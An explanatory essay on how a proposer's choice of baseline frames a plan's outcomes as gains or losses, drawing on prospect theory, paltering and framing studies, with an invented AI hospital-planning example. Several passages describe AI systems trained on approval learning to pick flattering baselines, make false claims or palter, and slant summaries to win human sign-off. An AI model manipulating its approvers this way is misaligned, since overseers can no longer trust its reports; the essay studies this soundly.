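# Proposer-chosen baselines: how the point of comparison turns a plan's outcomes into gains or losses

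## Proposals, baselines and reference points

People who propose a plan usually describe its expected outcomes by comparison, such as fewer accidents than last year or a smaller deficit than the treasury expected. The baseline is the state of affairs they compare against. The proposer (the person, organisation or AI system that puts the plan forward) usually chooses it, and the approver (whoever accepts or rejects the plan) reads the resulting comparison. The same outcome can be a gain against one baseline and a loss against another. People and some language models tend to judge gains and losses differently, so the choice of baseline can affect which plans are approved even when every number in the proposal is correct.

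In an invented example, an AI planning system proposes a change to a hospital's booking software and predicts that patients will then miss 110 appointments a month. They now miss 100. Without the change, the forecast is 130 and the worst case is 400. Last year's target was 80.

| Baseline | Missed appointments a month | The plan's 110, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Present figure | 100 | 10 worse |
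| Forecast without the plan | 130 | 20 better |
| Worst case without the plan | 400 | 290 better |
| Last year's target | 80 | 30 short |

All four comparisons are true. The hospital ends up with 110 missed appointments in each of them.

### Stated baseline, reference point and counterfactual

The stated baseline is the situation to which the proposal compares the plan's outcomes. The reference point is the level from which the approver actually counts gains and losses. The counterfactual is what would happen if nobody carried out the plan. These are easy to confuse because they coincide in the simplest cases, where the proposer compares the plan with the present situation, that situation would continue without the plan, and the approver is also thinking about the present.

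Suppose the planning system writes "290 fewer missed appointments than in the worst case". The stated baseline is 400. The manager who has to sign the proposal has seen about 100 missed appointments a month for years, so her reference point is 100, and to her the plan looks like 10 more. The counterfactual is 130, so the plan's actual effect is a reduction of 20, which neither the proposal nor the manager's own comparison shows.

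Where approvers get their reference points is still an open empirical question. In *Searching for the Reference Point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) had 139 students and employees of a Moldovan university make 70 choices each between gambles, with prizes of up to a week's salary. They then estimated which of six rules for setting a reference point best explained each person's choices. More than sixty percent of the participants used either the status quo or a security level, which is the better of the options' worst outcomes. About a fifth used some expectation instead.

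The security rule gives an odd result in the hospital example. If the plan's 110 is certain, its worst outcome is 110, while the worst outcome of refusing is 400. A manager who followed the rule would count from 110, although nobody had offered it as a baseline. The plan would then be neither a gain nor a loss, and refusing it would be a gamble with a forecast loss of 20. The Moldovan participants were choosing between sums of money and had no proposer talking to them, so the experiment can't show how far a stated baseline would have influenced them.

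The proposal's wording still has some influence on the approver's reference point. *Framing* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2016) quotes the original definition of a "decision frame" by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, under which a person's conception of a choice depends partly on how the problem is formulated and partly on the person's own norms, habits and characteristics. A proposer fully controls the stated baseline, but controls the reference point only as far as the approver allows.

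A proposal can leave out the comparison and give only the resulting level, such as 110 missed appointments a month. "20 fewer" gives only a difference, and without the baseline's value it could leave the hospital with 5 missed appointments a month or 5,000. But readers who don't know the hospital can't tell from the level alone whether 110 is a lot. They will look for something to compare it with, and may well use whatever comparison is most readily available.

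A proposer can build a baseline into a description without meaning to, because words that seem to describe only a level can also imply a reference point. In *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018) asked 200 people in Japan to describe a 500 ml glass with 250 ml of water in it. "Half full" was chosen by 40% of those who read that the glass had started out empty and 21% of those who read that it had started out full. In a second experiment, participants instead saw a picture of a nearly empty or nearly full glass beforehand and estimated how much water was in it. The gap was about the same size (52% against 33%), and none of the people whose wording fitted the picture gave the picture as their reason.

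Readers pick up on such choices, with good reason. Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that "75% lean" and "25% fat" are logically equivalent descriptions of ground beef, but listeners can still learn different things from them because speakers don't choose between them at random. Suppose a speaker chooses between two wordings, "A" and "B". If speakers are more likely to say "A" when some background fact C holds than when it doesn't, so that P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B"). For example, hearing "half full" is some evidence that the glass has been filling up.

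The four hospital comparisons aren't logically equivalent, since each adds a separate fact (the forecast, the target and so on), but the argument still applies. An approver who reads "20 fewer than forecast" may infer that a knowledgeable person would compare the plan with the forecast. That inference is sensible when the writer is disinterested, but not when a proposer has tried several baselines and kept the one that made the plan look best.

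### Gains and losses

None of this would have much effect on an approver who gave every missed appointment the same weight and looked at both options. Adopting the plan is 10 worse than the present figure and doing nothing is 30 worse; compared with the worst case, they are 290 and 270 better. Adoption is better by 20 either way. But an approver who sees a figure for the plan alone may use a cruder rule and approve whatever counts as an improvement. Even without any special psychology, that approver would accept the plan against a baseline of 130 and reject it against a baseline of 100.

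Human psychology makes the problem of proposer-chosen baselines worse. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose when outcomes are uncertain. It starts from reference dependence, the idea that people care much more about changes from a reference point than about the final state. The theory also describes two tendencies in how people weigh those changes.

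Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Kahneman and Tversky noted that most people dislike a bet with an even chance of winning or losing the same amount, and dislike it more as the stake goes up.

Diminishing sensitivity is the tendency for a given difference to matter less the further it lies from the reference point. The step from a gain of 100 to a gain of 200 seems bigger than the step from 1,100 to 1,200. The same is true of losses, unless they are too large for the person to bear. Kahneman and Tversky drew both tendencies as one curve, the value function, and the values it assigns can reverse a choice.

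Their examples are about money, so applying them to missed appointments takes an extra assumption, though not a far-fetched one. Under that assumption, a manager who counts from 100 sees the plan as a loss of 10, which weighs more with her than a gain of 10 would. She also readily notices the difference of 20 appointments between the plan and doing nothing, because both outcomes are close to her reference point. A manager who counts from 400 compares a gain of 290 with a gain of 270 and finds it hard to care about the difference. A remote baseline therefore makes the plan look good but also makes it hard to distinguish from the alternatives, including doing nothing.

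### A flattering comparison and a false counterfactual

People who object to the baseline in a proposal may mean that it flatters the plan, or that it misstates what would happen without the plan. If the planning system writes "110 missed appointments a month, against a worst case of 400", the comparison is true but flattering, which is presumably why it's there. If the system writes "without this change, patients will miss 400 appointments a month", the claim is false, because the forecast without the change is 130. For the same reason, it is false to say that the plan prevents 290 missed appointments a month, when it prevents 20. This second proposal uses a worst-case counterfactual, the worst thing that could happen without the plan, as if it were what would happen.

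Either fault can occur without the other. A proposer who says "20 fewer than forecast" may have chosen that baseline to serve itself and still have forecast honestly. If an honest forecast would have been 105, the same words would hide that the plan makes things worse by 5. A proposer can also get the counterfactual wrong in a way that hurts its own case, by forecasting 105 when the figure would actually be 130.

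Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define paltering as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". They distinguish it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, where the deceiver stays silent about something relevant. In their example, a recruiter has found only one acceptable candidate, Claire. During salary talks, the recruiter truthfully tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest came to interview, which leads her to think that she has rivals.

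A flattering baseline is paltering when the proposer intends the approver to believe something false, such as that the plan prevents 290 missed appointments. But a proposer can use one without intending to mislead. The people in Honda and colleagues' experiments whose choice of words was influenced by a picture were not trying to mislead anyone. Similarly, a false counterfactual can be a lie or a forecasting error.

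It would be a mistake to treat the true version as the mild one. In Rogers and colleagues' negotiation experiments, people who paltered did about as well for themselves as people who lied. They thought paltering more ethical than lying, but the people they had misled, once they found out, judged the two much alike. (One of the authors, Francesca Gino, later faced allegations of fabricated data in other papers. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of where the data for this one came from, three of her co-authors state that she took part in collecting data only for the second pilot study, and not for the six experiments.)

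The two faults also call for different checks. An approver who suspects a false counterfactual can ask what the forecast is, who made it and what it assumes. The best time to ask is before approval, because afterwards nobody can observe the month without the plan. A flattering comparison passes this check because it contains nothing false. Seeing the level itself, the other comparisons or a fixed reference helps in that case. A fixed reference is a baseline that a rule or someone other than the proposer sets for every proposal alike.

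### When one party writes and another approves

An approver usually knows less about a plan than its author does, and often has little information beyond what the author wrote. This has long been true of budgets, grant applications and building permits, and it now applies to AI systems too. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes runs in which an AI agent had to submit a complete research plan for training another model before any training began, and a reviewer either approved the plan or sent it back with reasons. In one run, the agent first proposed training on 10,000 to 30,000 worked examples. The reviewer objected, then approved a second version that used at most 3,000. This is close to the best case, because the reviewer understood the subject well enough to challenge the substance of the plan.

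*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that it becomes impossible for humans to approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them, and recommends structured human decisions at defined points instead. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement, the "approval gate", in which fixed rules block dangerous actions and let low-risk ones through, and a human decides the rest. Users who get too many requests develop "approval fatigue" and click approve by reflex. The human therefore decides the cases that no rule could settle, possibly in a hurry and quite likely on the basis of the agent's own summary, so the baseline in that summary can strongly influence the decision.

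If developers train the system on approval, it may learn to choose baselines that make its plans look better without being told to. If proposals with such baselines win approval more often, the training will favour them, and the hospital's planning system will drift towards comparing everything with 400.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for something close to this, though not for baselines in particular. It studied shopping assistants before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying the people who rated their answers. When a product lacked the feature the user wanted, one small model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had it in 12% of cases before training and 68% afterwards. When the model had no information either way, the figure rose from 21% to 85%. Paltering also became more common, and the harm associated with it, measured by how well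 users' purchases turned out, nearly doubled. The harm associated with unverified claims hardly changed.

These models were small and are now old. False claims and paltering both increased under the same reward, but the finding about false claims is firmer because the human raters barely agreed on which answers counted as paltering.

Newer models slant their descriptions without any extra training when given a reason to. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 language-model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4, the same six true facts about a decision, three in favour and three against. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with an aim such as approval or enrolment. The models hardly ever dropped the unfavourable facts, but they tended to move the favourable ones forward and change the wording. On a scale from −1 (worded against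 the institution's aim) to 1 (worded in its favour), the average shift ran from about 0.15 to 0.30, depending on the model. For example, a maximum of $8,900 became "just $8,900", which keeps the figure but implies a comparison with a higher one. The models had to work with the facts they were given, whereas a proposer who can also choose the baseline has more room to slant the description.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) offers some evidence to the contrary. It tests eight AI models in a standard economic model of advice, where an adviser knows a number and would like the listener to act as if it were higher. Theory predicts that the adviser will reveal only a rough range. Without a hint, the models instead reported the true number plus a constant equal to their bias, which a listener who knows the bias can subtract. The stronger models could work out the vague strategy exactly when given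 a hint about its form, so they had the ability but didn't use it. However, being vague gave the adviser no advantage in that set-up, and the paper leaves open what the models would do where it does.

If a proposer chooses a flattering baseline but gives its value, an approver can still calculate the plan's outcome by subtraction. For example, 290 fewer missed appointments than a baseline of 400 leaves 110. An approver who reads only "290 fewer missed appointments" can't calculate that total.

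## How a change of baseline reverses a choice

Whether loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity can reverse a choice depends on how strong they are. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the strength of both in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). They had 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford choose repeatedly between gambles and sure sums of money, and fitted a curve to each student's choices.

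### The value function

Let x be the difference between an outcome and the reference point, positive for gains and negative for losses. The value function is then:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent, 0.88, produces diminishing sensitivity. With an exponent of 1, each half of the curve would be a straight line, and with anything less it flattens as x grows. The loss weight, 2.25, produces loss aversion. A gain of 10 is worth 7.6, while a loss of 10 is worth −17.1. The exponent and the loss weight are both medians across the students. The raw answers show similar loss aversion, since the median student would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if they could win about $202.

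Later work puts the loss weight below 2.25. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent interval from 1.820 to 2.102. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists two smaller meta-analyses with even lower estimates. One found 1.31 from 17 studies of financial lotteries, and the other found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, from 33 studies of how consumers choose brands. Losses do seem to weigh more than gains on average, but these estimates vary too much for the second decimal place to be reliable, and perhaps even the first.

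The calculations below leave out prospect theory's second component, probability weighting, which describes how people tend to give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or large ones too little. In Tversky and Kahneman's formula, an even chance of the better of two gains counts for about 0.42 instead of 0.5. Leaving this component out makes the baseline's own effect easier to see, and including it wouldn't change which option is preferred from any of the hospital's four baselines.

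### Two versions of the hospital plan

Suppose the planning system offers two versions of its software change. The cautious version would certainly lead to 110 missed appointments a month. The ambitious version has an even chance of leading to 90 or 130. Both average 110, so a manager who cared only about the average would have no preference. Fewer missed appointments are better, so the gain is the baseline minus the outcome.

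Measured against the forecast of 130, the cautious version has the higher value. It is a sure gain of 20, worth 14.0, while the ambitious version is an even chance of gaining 40 or nothing, worth 12.8. Measured against last year's target of 80, the ambitious version has the higher value. It is an even chance of losing 10 or 50, worth −43.7, while the cautious version is a sure loss of 30, worth −44.9.

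| Baseline | Certain 110 | Even chance of 90 or 130 | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (worst case) | 146.9 | 146.8 | Almost level |
| 130 (forecast) | 14.0 | 12.8 | Certain 110 |
| 100 (present figure) | −17.1 | −18.6 | Certain 110 |
| 80 (last year's target) | −44.9 | −43.7 | Even chance |

Diminishing sensitivity causes the reversal between the baselines of 130 and 80. Among gains, the second 20 appointments add less value than the first 20, so a 50% chance of gaining 40 is worth less than a sure gain of 20. Among losses, falling from 30 short to 50 short hurts less than climbing from 30 short to 10 short helps, so a manager who is already well below target has a reason to gamble. From a baseline of 400, every outcome is so far from the baseline that the value curve is nearly straight, and the two versions are worth almost the same.

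A change of baseline can also reverse a bettor's choice. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman describe a man who has lost $140 at the racetrack during the afternoon and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot in the last race. If he compares the outcomes with the money he has now, he could gain $140 or lose $10. If he compares them with what he had at the start of the day, he could break even or increase his loss from $140 to $150, and the extra $10 barely matters to him. Tversky and Kahneman point out that bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day.

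The loss weight does not affect the reversal. From 130 nothing counts as a loss, so the weight does not apply, and from 80 everything does, so the weight scales both versions equally. The weight matters when the baseline falls between the possible outcomes. From the present figure of 100, the ambitious version could gain 10 or lose 30, while the cautious version loses 10. The cautious version wins here only if the loss weight is above about 1.59. Brown and colleagues' average is high enough, but with the 1.31 from the lottery studies, the ambitious version would win.

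When every outcome is certain, changing the baseline can't reverse their order, because the value function always gives a better outcome a higher value. It can still change how much a difference matters. Suppose a rival supplier offers software that would lead to exactly 100 missed appointments, against the plan's 110. The rival's advantage is worth 13.5 with a baseline of 80 missed appointments, 6.0 with a baseline of 130 and 4.4 with a baseline of 400. If the rival also costs more, and the manager counts the extra cost as 5 on the same scale, she chooses the rival when the baseline is 80 or 130 and the plan when it is 400.

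Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people whether they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a calculator. When the baseline price was $15, 68 percent said they would, but when it was $125, only 29 percent did, even though the drive and the saving were the same.

### When the baseline cancels out

Suppose instead that every missed appointment has the same value k, whether it counts as a gain or a loss and however far it lies from the baseline. The value function is then a straight line, v(x) = kx, with k greater than zero. Let b be the baseline, and let option A lead to the outcomes a₁, a₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The value of A is the sum of the terms pᵢ × k(b − aᵢ). The probabilities add up to 1, so this comes to:

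V(A) = kb − kE(A)

E(A) is the expected number of missed appointments under A. The same steps give V(B) = kb − kE(B) for a second option, and subtracting one from the other gives:

V(A) − V(B) = k[E(B) − E(A)]

The baseline cancels out. The option with the lower expected number of missed appointments ranks first from every baseline, so a proposer can't change the ranking by choosing 400 instead of 130.

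The result holds only if the value function is a straight line with no bend at zero, because loss aversion alone can overturn it when the baseline lies between the outcomes. Outcomes must also be weighted by their stated probabilities, and both options must be measured from the same baseline. If the planning system describes its own plan as "290 fewer than the worst case" and the rival's 100 as "no better than today", it has changed the baseline for only one option. An approver who treats those two figures as comparable will go wrong even if her value function is perfectly straight.

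### Three ways a baseline still matters

A baseline can change a decision through the shape of the value function, by taking the place of the real alternative in the comparison, or by giving the approver information about the world. All three can lead to the same vote, so they are easy to confuse.

The hospital calculation relies on the shape of the manager's value function. She sees both versions of the plan, counts both from one baseline and makes no error about the facts, yet her choice changes when the baseline moves. This happens only if she adopts the stated baseline as her reference point, which people don't always do. For example, *Framing, Expectations and Reference Points* (März, 2016) found that describing the same pay as €5 plus a bonus or €15 minus a deduction changed attitudes to risk only among people who then received the lower amount.

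Substitution can reverse a choice even without curvature. A manager who approves any apparent improvement is in effect scoring the cautious version as b − 110 and rejection as zero, as though the hospital would get the baseline if she said no. Moving the baseline then changes the plan's score but not the score for rejection, so the baseline no longer cancels. She will approve the plan with any baseline above 110, so 130 works as well as 400. (If she required an improvement of at least 50 to justify the disruption, only 400 of the two would be enough.) If she scored rejection as b − 130 instead, the baseline would cancel again.

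An approver can also treat the baseline as evidence, which can change her estimate of the plan's benefit even if her value function is straight and her arithmetic is correct. Suppose the manager expects 130 missed appointments without the plan, then reads a proposal that mentions 400. She reasons that nobody would mention 400 if it were impossible, and gives it a 10 percent chance. Her expected figure without the plan becomes 0.9 × 130 + 0.1 × 400 = 157, so her estimate of the plan's benefit rises from 20 to 47 fewer missed appointments.

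*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model in which a sender picks a framing that sets the receiver's initial belief about the state of the world. The receiver then chooses the best action given that belief and any further information. The framing does not change how much the receiver values an outcome. The paper cites earlier experiments in which people played the same game differently depending on whether it was called the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game", presumably because the name affected what they expected from the other players.

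The difference matters for anyone trying to fix the problem. Showing a manager the real consequences of saying no removes her need for a substitute, and giving her a forecast she trusts leaves her little to infer from a mention of 400, but neither changes the curve.

### The proposer's problem

A proposer that only wants approval should choose the baseline b that maximises P(approval | b) from those it could truthfully state for the plan. The plan's quality matters to this choice only to the extent that the approver can detect it.

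The best baseline for the proposer depends on what the manager is comparing. If she votes on the cautious version alone, any baseline above 110 will do. If she is choosing between the cautious and ambitious versions, a proposer who favours the cautious one should pick 100 over the forecast of 130 or the most frightening baseline, 400. A baseline of 100 gives the cautious version an advantage of 1.6, compared with 1.1 at 130 and almost nothing at 400, even though 400 works when the cautious version is the only plan. A baseline of 110, the cautious version's own result, would do far better than any of these three. The ambitious version would then be an even chance of winning or losing 20, and loss aversion would put it 8.7 behind the cautious one.

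During a debate about passing some of the cost of card payments on to customers, credit-card industry representatives asked that shops call the price difference a cash discount rather than a credit-card surcharge. Customers would pay the same two prices under either name. Tversky and Kahneman, who took the example from the economist Richard Thaler, explain the request by loss aversion. Calling the difference a discount makes the higher price the normal one, so card users only miss a gain, whereas calling it a surcharge makes the lower price normal, so they suffer a loss.

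Dütting and colleagues prove that when a sender can change only the framing, even finding a roughly optimal belief to induce is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. They also show that a tiny change in the receiver's belief can make the sender's payoff jump, as it would if a manager were almost undecided between yes and no. But a proposer with four baselines can try them all, so this difficulty gives the manager little protection. In their experiments, language models estimated how readers would respond to advertising slogans and then searched for better ones, so a proposer needn't test framings on real readers.

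### The disease problem

The best-known evidence that a change of baseline can reverse a choice also comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option.

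A second group of 155 read about the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time 22 percent chose the certain option.

Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, explain the result as a change of reference state. The "saved" wording measures outcomes from a world where the disease has killed all 600, and the "die" wording from one where it has killed nobody. In the hospital example, the first baseline corresponds to the forecast without a plan and the second to something like a target. The value function predicts the preferred option under both wordings, provided that a curve fitted to money can be applied to human lives. Saving 200 is worth 105.9, against 92.8 for the gamble, and losing 400 is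 worth −438.5, against −417.7 for the gamble.

People can keep both preferences even after they notice the inconsistency. Kahneman and Tversky report that respondents who had given conflicting answers were puzzled. After rereading the problems, they still wanted the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other, although they also wanted to be consistent.

However, Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, notes that about a quarter of participants in the classic experiment chose against prospect theory's prediction, and that the theory does not explain such errors. Researchers usually test whether choices differ from an even split, and they do. But the theory strictly predicts unanimous choices, and the results differ from that too.

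Researchers also disagree about where people count from. Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference-Point Theory*, argue that the reference point is the certain option itself, so people count from 200 saved in one version and 400 lost in the other. On this view, the wording changes how people feel about the certain option. People who feel good about it mostly fear a change for the worse and hold on to it, while people who feel bad about it are drawn to the chance of something better. A proposer could exploit that just as well, by calling 110 missed appointments "20 better than forecast" or "30 short of target".

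### Does "200 saved" mean "at least 200 saved"?

The psychologist David Mandel objected, more basically, that the two versions may not describe the same outcomes. In ordinary speech, a number often means "at least" that many, so someone who says she has two tickets to spare may have three. If people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", the certain option is better on average than the gamble, and if they read "400 people will die" as "at least 400", the certain option is worse. It would then be sensible to choose the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second, and the reversal would not depend on reference points.

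Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58 percent chose the certain option when it was described in terms of lives saved and 26 percent when it was described in terms of deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 percent, so the gap fell by half. But each condition had only about 38 people, and a drop of that size could easily have been chance (p = .293). In another experiment, he asked people how they had understood the number. Most (64 percent) had taken it to mean "at least", and the framing effect appeared among them but not among those who had read it as exact. This looks like strong support, but he asked after they had chosen, so some may have settled on the reading that justified their choice.

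Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, writing as Joe and Leif (2013) in *Exactly*, repeated the "exactly" test with about 98 people per condition and found a strong framing effect (p < .001). Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a class exercise for years. Among 250 students over two years, 63 percent chose to save 200 for certain and 25 percent chose to let 400 die. Mandel welcomed the replication and published a longer reply on his own website, but these larger samples are evidence against his claim that the word "exactly" removes the effect.

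Another way to remove the ambiguity is to state what happens to everyone. "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved" accounts for all 600, so "200" cannot be read as "at least 200". Most earlier studies that described both options completely found no framing effect, which supported the critics. However, DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, reports a large test that did find one. The test repeated a 2024 experiment by DeKay and Dou, in which an effect had unexpectedly persisted with complete descriptions, but that comparison included only 97 people.

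For the new test, DeKay recruited 1,943 American adults and kept 1,697 after exclusions. Each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Participants saw different combinations of complete and incomplete descriptions, and the certain option came first or second at random. The framing effect persisted among the roughly 480 who read complete descriptions of both options. For them, the main remaining difference was whether the outcomes were described as people being saved or people dying. That is close to a pure change of baseline, and the "at least" reading can't explain its effect.

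Incomplete descriptions still seem to account for a good part of the classic result. In DeKay and Dou's experiment, the effect could grow, shrink or reverse depending on which outcomes the descriptions mentioned. Earlier studies had found a reversal when the certain option read "400 people will not be saved" in one version and "200 people will not die" in the other. A simple baseline account has trouble explaining this, since "not saved" still seems to count from 600 deaths. One rival explanation is that people prefer options described only by their good results to those described by both good and bad, and prefer either to those described only by their bad results. Another, fuzzy-trace theory, holds that people reduce the numbers to a gist, in which saving some people is better than perhaps saving none. Both explanations fit the results for incomplete descriptions well, but neither predicts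 an effect when the descriptions are complete.

A proposer can therefore choose both the baseline and which results to mention, two choices that the original disease problem combined. "20 fewer missed appointments than forecast" involves both, since it uses the forecast as the baseline and leaves out the 110 missed appointments that remain.

The effect seems weaker for plans that don't involve life and death. Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015), in *Choice in politics*, reproduced the reversal in the disease problem and then gave students and professionals three economic policy choices with the same structure. When the outcomes were described as gains, a clear majority chose the certain option each time. When they were described as losses, that majority disappeared in two of the choices and reversed only weakly in the third. Professionals were about as susceptible as students. For a committee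 approving a plan, losing a clear majority may be enough to change the outcome.

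## Do people and language models adopt the baseline they are given?

The manager's choice between the cautious and ambitious versions reverses only if she counts from the baseline in the proposal. If she counts from 100 regardless of the proposal, the planning system achieves little by writing 80 or 400. Most experiments test indirectly whether people or language models adopt a given baseline. They keep the outcome the same, change what it is compared with, and check whether the judgement changes.

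### Reference points people find for themselves

In their Moldovan experiment, Baillon and colleagues compared six rules that people might use to set a reference point. The table applies the rules to the hospital's choice between 110 missed appointments for certain and an even chance of 90 or 130.

| Rule | What the person counts from | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | The present position | 100 |
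| Security level | The best of the options' worst outcomes | 110 |
| Its bold counterpart | The worst of the options' best outcomes | 110 |
| Most likely outcome | The outcome with the highest probability | 110 |
| Expected value | Each option's own average | 110 for both |
| The option itself | Every outcome the same option could have produced | 110 for one, 90 and 130 for the other |

With Tversky and Kahneman's value function, the cautious version scores higher than the ambitious one under all six rules, although under the status quo rule this holds only if the loss weight is above about 1.59. A planning system that favours the ambitious version therefore has to get the manager to adopt a baseline from outside the choice, such as last year's target of 80.

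Most participants used one of the first two rules. If approvers are like them, most already have a way to find a reference point before they read a proposal's comparison.

But all six rules use only the payoffs and their probabilities. Baillon and colleagues cite Tversky and Kahneman's view that people usually measure gains and losses from their current position, but that aspirations, expectations, norms and social comparisons can shift the reference point. A proposal can appeal to any of these.

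A proposer can also move the security level without stating a baseline, by choosing which options to list. Suppose the planning system leaves out the cautious version and offers only the ambitious one. The worst outcome is now 130 if the manager approves and 400 if she refuses. Her security level therefore moves from 110 to 130, and measured from 130, no outcome of the ambitious version counts as a loss.

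### Last year's figure and other organisations

Proposals often compare an organisation with its own past or with its peers, and researchers in public administration have tested both comparisons. In experiments by Olsen (2017) with 3,443 Danish citizens, both influenced how people rated public services, and the comparison with peers had more influence.

*How Historical and Social Comparisons Influence Interpretations of Performance Information* (Webeck and Nicholson-Crotty, 2020) reports similar experiments with 300 American managers, half from the public sector and half from the private. They had 25 years of work experience on average. The managers read what share of a school's pupils had passed a standardised test (77% in English or 79% in maths) and rated the school's performance. A control group saw only the pass rate, while others also learned how it compared with the previous year or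 with other schools.

Managers who learned that the school did poorly against its peers rated it significantly lower than the control group did. The comparison with the previous year had no detectable effect. The managers may have ignored the past because the change from the previous year was only about 2%, while the comparison with peers could put the school in the bottom half locally.

Managers may not differ from other people here. *Compared to whom?* reports the same school experiment with students, citizens and public managers, and finds largely similar responses in all three groups.

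Even the effect of peers doesn't show that the managers adopted a new reference point. If most local schools do better than 77%, then 77% is probably not hard to reach there, and a manager with no loss aversion would be right to lower her rating. The experiments can't separate this inference from a change of reference point. The difference may not matter much to someone writing a proposal. It matters more that the clear effect came from an unfavourable comparison, so comparisons with peers may be more useful to a plan's opponents than to its proposer.

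### Cuts, increases and expertise

In *Reference point effects in legislative bargaining*, Christiansen and Kagel (2017) used a design that rules out this kind of inference. Participants bargained as members of a small legislature over spending cuts in one version and spending increases in the other. The two versions were equivalent in theory, with the same outcomes available in both. But agreement took longer over cuts, and the types of members who got their proposals passed differed between the two versions.

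Christiansen and Kagel attribute this to a change of reference point, combined with different responses to gains and losses. Their result is good evidence that a starting point can affect which proposals pass. But the starting point in their experiment was part of the bargaining problem, and a baseline that is only stated in a proposal may be easier to ignore.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from the effect of wording. Kuehnhanss and colleagues, whose economic versions of the disease problem produced weaker effects than the original, measured expertise by criteria public employers use when recruiting, such as education and work experience. When they tested whether these measures or the wording of the options predicted people's choices, only the wording had a significant effect across the scenarios.

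In 1988 Quattrone and Tversky found that people traded off jobs against inflation differently depending on how the question described the outcomes. Kuehnhanss and colleagues also repeated that question, which involves no gambles, but found no significant difference. The way outcomes are described may therefore affect one policy choice but not another, even with the same respondents.

### Language models as approvers

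Experiments on language models have mostly varied whether outcomes are worded as gains or losses, as in the disease problem. None of the studies below gave a model a plan with a stated baseline such as "against a worst case of 400". They test whether a model's choice depends on how the text describes an outcome. A stated baseline couldn't work through the value function without that dependence, but finding it doesn't prove that a baseline would work that way.

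In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models four scenarios: a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each offered a safe option that kept a third of what was at stake and a gamble that kept everything or nothing. The models received every scenario in both gain and loss wording. In some runs they could first open two, three or four of seven cards with more information about the options, such as cost, timing and the worst case.

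The table shows how much more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording, in percentage points.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

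Without cards, all six models were very sensitive to the wording. Giving them cards to read reduced the gap in 17 of 18 cases, and nearly removed it for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o-mini's gap shrank at first but then grew, and was larger with four cards than with none.

The smaller gap may not mean that information made the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, and with three or four cards to open, nearly every run included the one on the worst case. A model that leaned towards the gamble under loss wording therefore read mostly reasons to change its mind, which would shrink the gap even if the model were as sensitive to wording as before. The prompt was also formatted differently when there were no cards.

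For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak described as certain deaths. That scenario closely resembles the disease problem, which may well have been in their training data.

Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students, who chose how many cards to open. When students opened no cards or one, the safe option was 19 points more popular in the gain scenarios. When they opened more, there was no clear difference. But the students saw each scenario in only one wording, with the gain scenarios first, so this can't show that reading more cards made them less susceptible to the wording.

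### Advice that changes from "uncertain" to "no"

An approver can also hesitate instead of choosing between two options, and Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* that wording affects hesitation most. They wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and law. Each scenario gave either the chance of a good outcome or the equivalent chance of not getting it, such as "80% chance of success" or "20% chance of not succeeding". Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

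The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, but it switched directly between yes and no in only 0.6%. In about 60% of the changes, the answer was "uncertain" when the text gave the chance of success and "no" when it gave the chance of failure. This matters in an approval system, where "uncertain" might send a plan to a human and "no" might end it.

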